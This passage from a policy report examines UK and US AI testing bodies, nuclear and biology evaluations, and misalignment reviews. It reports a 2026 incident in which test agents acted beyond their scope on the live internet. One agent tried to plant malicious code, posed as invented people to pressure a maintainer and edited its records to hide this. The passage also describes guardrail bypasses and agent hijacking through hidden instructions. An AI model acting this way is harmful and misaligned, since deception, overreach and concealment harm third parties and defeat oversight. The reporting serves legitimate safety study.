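Security status seems to have mattered less for access to developers' models. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was "very well respected by developers" and got early access for that reason. Ministers have an interest in praising their own institute, but companies do benefit from skilled outside testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. Developers also trust it enough to let it switch off some of their safeguards during testing.

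### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the American company Anthropic launched Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, which one peer described as Mythos with guardrails. A minister told the Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to both before launch, and that testing the models had helped to identify risks in advance (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

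Another peer said that AISI had found ways around the models' guardrails before launch, including weaknesses that could expose instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed that the tests took place but neither confirmed nor disputed these findings. She also did not say whether Anthropic had fixed anything in response.

The government acted on what it learned by working with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators on the risks, particularly those from Mythos. The minister said that many basic security precautions also make attacks with the new models less effective. For instance, a hospital that installs updates promptly and limits who can log in would be harder to attack whichever model the attacker used.

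This advice probably reduced risk by helping possible victims prepare. If the peer's account is correct, AISI found a serious hazard but could not make the developer delay the launch. The US government had more power, and within days of the launch it used an export-control order to cut off foreign users.

### The July 2026 cyber tests

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. In late July 2026 it compared a new range with an existing one, running seven models 122 times in all. Staff gave the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse to find out the most that a capable attacker could do with the models.

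The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Investigators counted 19 such actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

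About one in five Mythos 5 runs therefore involved some unsanctioned action. That rate isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves, because the runs affected each other. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended more on alert people than on any technical barrier.

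AISI's own choices contributed to the misbehavior. The agents had open internet access, and nobody had told them not to deceive people. Some prompts contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. But in other runs, agents misbehaved when they had what they needed to finish the task properly. AISI could not say to what extent the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

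The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI had no system designed to monitor the tests as they happened, which Scientific American also pointed out.

Staff then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. AISI began building real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls, and checking past tests for similar behaviour. It also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Narayan reported that AISI was drawing on NCSC advice for its new safeguards. He said that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented this incident and the similar ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported.

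If he is right, AISI needed more help from security specialists before July, since the relevant expertise already existed elsewhere in government. This supports giving security agencies a larger advisory role, but not necessarily control. Within ten days, AISI published an embarrassing account of its own failure, including which models were involved and how often they misbehaved. Other laboratories could immediately use it to check their own tests. A classified investigation might have fixed AISI's problems equally well, but those laboratories would have learned less from it.

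### Testing without legal power

AISI can test only what companies agree to share. In January 2026 ministers were asked in a parliamentary question what they could do to delay or prohibit a model's release if AISI judged that the model posed a serious risk of helping people develop weapons of mass destruction. In his reply, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan identified no power to stop the release. He wrote that the government preferred to regulate AI where people use it, that procurement law could keep a risky supplier out of the public sector, and that other laws offered protection against chemical and biological incidents.

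If AISI found that a model gave useful instructions for making a nerve agent, and the developer disagreed that the risk was serious, ministers could refuse to buy the model and rely on existing controls on dangerous chemicals. The company could still release the model to the public the next day. EPA had far more authority over the companies that made CFCs.

Other governments can also interrupt voluntary access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing Politico, write that in September 2026 the White House asked American laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament in October, Narayan (2026) said that restoring access had taken weeks of discussions with the companies and the US government. By then AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's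 Gemini 4 Argon.

A British law might not have prevented this, because the companies would still have had to weigh it against their own government's wishes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of independent AI testers and to do more research on subjects such as verification, which means checking claims about how companies develop and run their models.

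In the June exchange in the Lords, the peer who described AISI's findings asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent dangerous launches. The minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to understand the risks in their own sectors. This is reasonable for a hospital's diagnostic tool, but it is less clear which regulator would deal with a general-purpose model that can help with both hacking and biology.

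The following month, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). The institute praised AISI's technical ability but saw a gap between identifying risks and preventing them. Its proposal would also address part of Khlaaf's concern, because evaluators with a legal right to test would depend less on staying on good terms with developers.

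The House of Commons committee that oversees AISI reached a similar view in November. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) stresses that AISI "is not a regulator" and lists ten gaps in British law and policy, including the lack of statutory access to models, of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt a release. In September, the committee's chair had complained in a letter to de Zoete that a meeting request made in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI had then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026).

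The government has moved towards legislation without committing itself to all of this. On 8 July Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law, as eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He noted that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were already giving AISI early access to their main models. By September ministers were exploring powers to restrict AI systems that pose serious national-security risks, according to Imogen Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026). In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

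A week after that speech, the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and health. The amendment's stated aim was to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Consultation with industry and more detailed regulations would follow.

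Elle Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause went much further and would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise those that refused. A foreign developer could come under the law as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model. Smith objected that Parliament would have little time to examine such broad powers, and that Britain could lose prompt access to American and Chinese models it depends on.

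She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. These figures suggest that regulation can delay or prevent releases, but AISI has no power to block them, so it cannot have caused the British delays that way.

If Smith's reading is correct, framing AI safety as a security issue may soon help give AISI the coercive authority it has always lacked. Ministers had promised a general AI bill, as a peer reminded them in June, but the first concrete proposal came through a law on cyber security. Such a law could still leave a civilian body in charge of testing. But powers designed to protect energy companies and hospitals from cyber-attacks might not cover a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

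On 30 November Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He hopes to reach an agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the proposed agreement would include incident reporting and independent safety checks, and that the government also plans further cyber-security reviews and legislation at home. AISI's tests still depend on the consent of the companies whose models it examines.

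## The US civilian testing centre

The United States set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, the same year as Britain. The Biden administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that maintains the country's measurement standards. NIST mostly writes voluntary guidance for companies, and the institute could not compel developers to do anything. The institute has since changed its name twice, and its job now includes competition with China, but its annual appropriation has not grown.

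### The agreements with developers

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement that gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. Under such agreements, according to slides NIST (2026) presented to its advisers, evaluators share their findings with the company in confidence so that it can improve its safeguards. The company also waives its terms of service, which normally forbid users to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. A tester can then spend a week trying to get a chatbot to explain how to culture a pathogen without having the account closed.

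This access led to at least one repair. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the institute, by then renamed, had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent could have impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day.

Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also agreed to let the government test their models. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the description of these agreements from its website without explanation, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. All the agreements are voluntary.

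### Two changes of name

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quoted his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He also promised the centre would keep AI systems secure. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, called this language "somewhat contradictory", because the centre was to uphold national-security standards without letting them limit innovators. Americans for Responsible Innovation was more hopeful. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name.

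The centre has kept much of its mission and still leads unclassified tests of whether models could help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. But SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy, reported that Lutnick also made it industry's main point of contact in government. Its other tasks include comparing American AI with that of adversaries, looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other governments.

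That last task could make it harder to reduce risk. If a European law required an American developer to fix a dangerous flaw, the US body best able to confirm the flaw might also have to argue against the law. By March 2026, NIST listed five focus areas for the centre, including the spread of AI through the American economy and "strategic competition between the U.S. and China". The area closest to AI safety was support for the secure deployment of American AI.

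The centre's second change of name came from a change in federal terminology, not in its mission. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Trump had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The order kept the existing legal definition of AI.

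CAISI accordingly became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) within two weeks of the order. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) already used the new name on 12 October. The tasks listed on NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are almost the same as those Lutnick announced in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

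### The budget

Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026. It had given the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies pay for new technology, lent a further $10 million across fiscal 2025 and 2026. Counting half of that loan, the centre had about $15 million for 2026.

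The loan is the only extra money the centre has received. It predates the centre's 2025 reorganisation and new mission, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The loan was meant to help the government adopt AI safely and to test models for dual-use capabilities, which can be used for both helpful and harmful ends.

Several proposals would give the centre more:

| Proposal | Annual amount | Status in July 2026 |
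|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Approved by the House science committee |
| President's budget request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Awaiting a decision by Congress |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Draft, not yet introduced |

The president requested an $11 million base for the centre and $16 million to expand it. This is part of a $173 million request for NIST's work on measurement and standards for new technologies, but the rest is not for the centre.

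Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the $20 million bill, believes the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment to that effect in June and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need, FedScoop reported. Transformer's sources gave another reason, a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, then $20 million. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

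IFP estimates that the centre would need about $84 million a year to do all the jobs the Trump administration has given it, which is less than the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) spends in an hour. Basic tests and standards alone would cost about $26 million a year, so the $20 million bill would fall short of even that. In November 2026 the centre's budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

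### Staff and technical work

The centre has less than a third as many staff as AISI, but Transformer reports that many people consider its technical talent among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning language models at OpenAI.

Hiring more people like him is expensive. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so the whole $10 million appropriation would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing or outside experts. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that it was hard to recruit people who could easily earn more in industry. He hoped to attract them for limited "tours of duty".

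Some of the centre's best-known work is on the hijacking of AI agents. If an office worker asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to send the company's files to a stranger, a badly protected agent may send them. To study such attacks safely, the centre built a copy of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic AI-written files.

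It also built a system that searches for attacks automatically. The system tries many attacks, keeps the ones that work best, varies them and tries again. Researchers can use it to measure how much effort it takes to defeat a particular model. They found that standard security tests often make models look safer than they are, because real attackers adapt after failing.

According to NIST, the same system showed that Chinese models were much easier to hijack than leading American ones. This finding is useful to the US in its competition with China, but also to any business choosing a model. The centre also studied whether models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, repeat Communist Party narratives, which has less to do with safety.

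In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark and the first from its partnership with the centre. Scale says the government chose to start with chemistry. The benchmark has 600 questions about ordinary-looking chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and Scale keeps them private so developers cannot train models on them. About 30 frontier models averaged roughly 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%. The models still answered most of the questions they identified as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

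The centre has fewer public findings from its tests of the newest American models. Transformer reported that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, describe several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This may understate the centre's contribution, because it shares results with companies in confidence. But AISI also works under agreements with developers, and the documents still included its findings.

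### Leadership and influence in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. If that is right, officials gave up a well-qualified evaluator for a political reason. It is less clear that they knowingly accepted a greater risk to the public, since they may have worried that he would favour his former employer.

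His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and other staff had left. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was filling in as director.

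Meanwhile the government made its most important decisions yet about frontier models. In June it restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 with an export-control order, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The Commerce Department, the centre's parent, issued the export-control order, and the centre appears to have tested Anthropic's technology days earlier. Fall received a briefing on what the models could do and later held technical meetings with the company.

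Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. The people who mattered were the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick seems to have mattered less. Secret advice could have had more effect than outsiders realise, but nobody in government or at the companies had any legal duty to follow it.

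That summer, the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, so outsiders could not compare the testers' findings with the government's decisions.

### Why it stayed small

The centre's experience suggests that security framing is not enough to bring money. Lutnick gave it a mission focused on national security and foreign rivals in June 2025, and the next appropriation was the same $10 million as before. The best evidence that the framing does help is the president's request for $27 million, because much of the increase would pay for studying Chinese models and testing frontier systems quickly. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

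No security agency owned the centre, paid for it or protected its budget, and its own tests are unclassified. Supporters of national-security ownership could therefore fairly object that the centre's small budget doesn't show how much a defence agency would have received for the same work. But AISI got its much larger budget without a security agency in charge.

The centre gets help from security experts through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce it chairs whose members include the NSA and the departments of War, Energy and Homeland Security. This lets a civilian body draw on specialist knowledge and pass on its findings without handing over control, much as the EPA drew on a weapons laboratory's model of the ozone layer.

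Security status did not guarantee access to models either. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, helps protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services from hackers. IFP reported that the agency still had no access to Anthropic's first Mythos model weeks after the model's release in April 2026. The testing centre had meanwhile negotiated early access to frontier models, even though it was part of a standards agency.

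No act of Congress sets out the centre's duties, so an administration can change its mission, silence it or close it fairly easily. The lack of a statute explains this insecurity better than it explains the centre's size, because AISI has no power over companies either and still has more money and influence. One reason may be that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

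A lack of political support, particularly among the people who set budgets, probably explains more. The House science committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously, its senior Democrat said she would have backed $100 million, and OpenAI has asked for the centre to get more money. But by November Congress had not raised the appropriation.

The administration could have given the centre more money without waiting for Congress. IFP points out that NIST has about $1.1 billion for its core research and that its leaders can redirect roughly 70% of it. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of that redirectable money. The centre's small size was therefore partly a choice, though there may be good reasons for it, since other NIST laboratories would lose the money.

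Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, expects a frightening incident to suddenly increase support. Such an incident had already strengthened the case by July, when OpenAI disclosed that its model had attacked Hugging Face. At a hearing that week, Obernolte told Kratsios that the incident "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission".

### Where the centre should go

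Some members of the House science committee have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, War or State department. Their main argument is that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. If testers at Commerce advised delaying a profitable model, they would be asking their own department to act against part of its purpose. The events of 2026 partly support this argument.

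The Department of Energy has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Department of War has expertise in military uses of AI, and the State Department has diplomatic experience that would matter if countries negotiated common rules.

But moving the centre to another department would replace one conflict of aims with another. The Department of War's January strategy, for example, treats delay as the greater danger. The State Department would bring diplomats but would still need technical staff from elsewhere. The Department of Energy looks like the strongest candidate because it has computers and scientists, though the centre can already work with both through the taskforce. Nothing in the centre's record suggests that its testers needed a different department more than money and someone obliged to listen to them.

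Obernolte's bill would establish the centre in law and keep it in its current place in government. The centre could continue its present work with slightly more money, and researchers might be more willing to join an institution that the next administration could not easily abolish. It could also keep its ties to companies and publish unclassified findings, if the administration allowed it to. However, companies would still be free to ignore those findings, and a statute would not necessarily protect a director from dismissal unless Congress included a specific rule.

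The bill also orders a study of whether the centre should leave NIST for another Commerce office or become a separate agency within the department. The draft Great American AI Act would move the centre out of NIST and have it license private auditors. Every frontier developer would have to hire one but would not have to follow its recommendations, so this would be a limited form of coercive authority. Most Democrats oppose the draft because it would override too many state AI laws, so it is unlikely to pass in this Congress.

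The White House has been taking more control. In about April 2026 Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. In October Reuters reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with Commerce. That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar", to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country's lead in AI.

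Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and money. Kratsios and Cairncross were already helping to run the centre when the government made its decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, and the centre's tests had little influence then.

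## Nuclear testing by cleared experts, and what others can test

In the US, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), rather than the civilian testing centre, is responsible for checking whether AI models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The NNSA is the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to stop other states and terrorists from getting their own. This testing is the strongest example of a safety task that needs people with security clearances, because the correct answers are state secrets.

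### Why a company cannot mark the answers

Suppose a model gives a tester a detailed, confident reply about how to improve a crude nuclear bomb design. The company needs to stop the model from repeating the reply if it is correct, but a wrong reply may do little more than waste a bomb-maker's time. Only someone who knows how real weapons work can tell whether it is correct, and US law restricts who may have that knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 keeps information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons secret unless the government has decided to release it. Seeing it requires a clearance and an official reason, and an AI company's staff normally have neither.

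Even a short verdict from a cleared expert could reveal a secret. If an official read ten of a model's replies and told the company that only the seventh was correct, the company would know which reply contained real weapons information, and so would anyone who broke into its files. The NNSA therefore gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on that model's abilities and safety. Anthropic does not run its own tests of the model's nuclear knowledge.

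### From classified tests to a classifier

Anthropic dates its formal partnership with the NNSA to February 2024. That April, the agency's experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, attacking the model to find its weaknesses. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that they worked in a top-secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The pilot programme moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

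Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Claude ever revealed a secret or came close to doing so.

After a year of tests, the two organisations began building a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic announced it in August 2025. It separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. This avoids part of the secrecy problem, because the classifier has to detect signs that somebody is trying to develop a weapon but doesn't have to determine whether the model's answers would work.

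Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the partners built the classifier. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs, based on its red-teaming, and kept the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with Anthropic. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier. To test it, they needed conversations that both sides could see, but the NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' chats. So Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

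The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

These figures come from a small set of invented prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Every error was a worrying prompt that the classifier failed to flag, so the reported rates imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying. In a set of 300, about 80 would then be harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them almost half the time.

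An error rate of 1% would matter a lot in real use, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear topics has an innocent reason. If ten of 100,000 such conversations came from people who want a weapon, the classifier would probably catch nine or ten of those people, but it would also flag about 1,000 students, journalists and engineers.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of real Claude conversations. The classifier produced some false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging conversations that were only about current affairs. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had enough context to classify these as harmless. Anthropic found that real conversations were more varied than its artificial ones and judged that the classifier still performed well, but it gave no error rates for live use.

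The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending alarming prompts without knowing it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test because nobody had written those prompts to suit the classifier. But a careful spy would try to sound like an ordinary engineer, and Anthropic did not report that the classifier had caught any real attempt at misuse.

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that the project achieves much. She considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a bomb "security theater", according to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*. In her view, a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude's training data contained no nuclear secrets, the classifier has no secrets to protect.

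But a model might derive a secret that was not in its training data. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had no clearance and had used unclassified sources. A model trained on a large amount of published physics might assemble something similar, and only cleared experts could confirm that it had. The NNSA's test results would be the best evidence on whether Khlaaf is right about Claude, but they are not public.

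The NNSA's security status let it offer expertise that Anthropic could not have hired from a university, and the result was a new safeguard. The NNSA assisted by supplying that expertise and checking the results, while Anthropic built the classifier and decided where to use it. The agency had little reason to withhold help, since preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is part of its job and the United States gains nothing when a public chatbot explains how to make one.

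Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. The Forum warns in *AI-Nuclear Workstream* that publications on AI and nuclear threats can be dangerous, and it releases material only after expert review. The public therefore learns little about how well any company is doing, even though companies can learn from each other.

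### The review of Anthropic's contracts

At the end of February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models. He gave agencies six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

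The Opus 4.6 report, from earlier that month, had described the nuclear partnership as continuing. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had no section on nuclear risks. This does not show that the tests had stopped, because Anthropic had by then organised its weapons thresholds around chemical and biological risks alone and had never published the NNSA's results.

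If the tests did stop, a quarrel about something else led the government to give up a check on whether a leading model reveals nuclear secrets. A civilian agency would have had to obey the same presidential order, so keeping the work away from security bodies would not have protected it. But when a company works closely with the government on defence, a dispute over one contract may threaten all the others.

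### Who tests what

The NNSA's role became official policy in October 2024, when President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. The *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* gave the Department of Energy 120 days to start developing rapid, systematic tests of whether models create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. Radiological weapons, such as dirty bombs, spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The department also had to report to the president on these risks every year, according to the American Institute of Physics.

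*White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a summary by the law firm Covington, says the memorandum excluded nuclear risks from the civilian institute's testing. The legal publication Lawfare described how the memorandum divided the rest of the testing.

| Body | Risks it was to test from 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act on their own | Continues as CAISI (called CAISSI since autumn 2026) |
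| Department of Energy, through the NNSA | Nuclear and radiological | Anthropic reported continuing work in February, before the contract review |
| NSA | Hacking | Has a larger role under Executive Order 14409 |
| Department of Homeland Security | Chemical and biological weapons | Takes part in the TRAINS taskforce |

Some of these duties overlap because the civilian institute was to run unclassified tests, while the other agencies could use classified information. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) noted that the institute's work included biosecurity and depended on companies volunteering. The memorandum gave government testers a clear division of work but not the power to demand a model.

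Trump has since repealed Biden's 2023 executive order, which called for the memorandum. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the memorandum as enacted in its entry *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), but that listing is little evidence of how closely agencies still follow it. In practice, most of the division of work was still in place in early 2026.

The same is true of TRAINS, the taskforce that CAISI chairs. The civilian institute set it up in November 2024, and its first members included the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, as well as the security bodies. Ten national laboratories also joined, according to one of them, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, NIST reported, and CAISI still led the taskforce.

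That month the newsletter article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that leading American companies had agreed to submit new models to TRAINS for testing before release. The tests were to cover hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. TRAINS therefore continued under a new president with a larger role, and a civilian standards agency was in charge of people with security clearances.

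### Biology

A biological weapon could kill as many people as a nuclear one, but much less of the relevant knowledge is secret. Virologists publish their methods, so a good virologist can judge a model's advice on growing a virus without classified information. It is harder to find out whether correct advice would let a beginner do the work, because cells die, samples get contaminated, and a written protocol may leave out things that an experienced scientist does without thinking.

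Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested whether AI models help novices with hands-on biology work. Frontier models already outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, but earlier hands-on studies had been brief or had involved ten people or fewer. The researchers recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned some of them to work with AI models available in mid-2025. They registered the trial in advance, used independent judges, and fixed their statistical plan before learning who had been in which group.

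The novices with AI help did not complete a core set of laboratory tasks significantly more often than those without it. A model that does well on a written exam may therefore help a beginner in the lab less than its score suggests.

This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but a result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a modest benefit. The tasks were also related to dangerous work without requiring anyone to produce a weapon, and models have improved a great deal since. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as able to meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, although it was not certain and called the judgement a precaution.

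The trial required a laboratory, volunteers, money and careful design, but no state secrets. Anthropic likewise used its own staff and outside specialists to test Mythos 5.1. Experts tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help, then scored its contribution from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, which meant the model saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The panel was so small that a different choice of experts could easily have changed the result.

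In another exercise, which avoided producing dangerous plans, five teams had 16 hours to design a defence for crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Each team had a biologist and a specialist in using language models. The two teams whose biologist was an expert in plant disease scored slightly higher on average. But the graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the other teams, and the best team without such an expert beat one of these two on every measure. The exercise showed Anthropic that the model had largely made up for missing expertise.

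Cleared experts can still help with biology tests. Governments keep some information about past weapons programmes and hostile groups secret, and these experts could use it to judge which kinds of assistance matter most. Anthropic had CAISI test whether Opus 4.6 could give biology experts accurate protocols and workable ideas "in a national security context". But companies and universities can do much of this testing without security clearances.

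### Misalignment and METR's reviews

Clearance is even less necessary for testing misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. No government has classified information showing whether Claude deceives its developers, and the developers themselves may not know.

Researchers look for misalignment by putting a model in situations where it could cheat, reading thousands of transcripts of its behaviour and examining the activity inside it. A model may behave well only because it recognises a test, so for Opus 4.6 Anthropic identified internal activity associated with that recognition, suppressed it and reran some of the tests. An outside evaluator would need skill in machine learning and access to the model's internals to repeat this experiment. To judge how the company uses the model, the evaluator would also need records of incidents, monitoring and staff experience.

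METR, the non-profit evaluator that AISI chose to review its July incident, has seen some of this evidence at Anthropic. To review the risk that Opus 4.6 might secretly sabotage work, METR (2026) used an unredacted version of the company's report and other private material, along with public research and its own measurements of what Claude models can do.

METR has been willing to criticise its host, Anthropic. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

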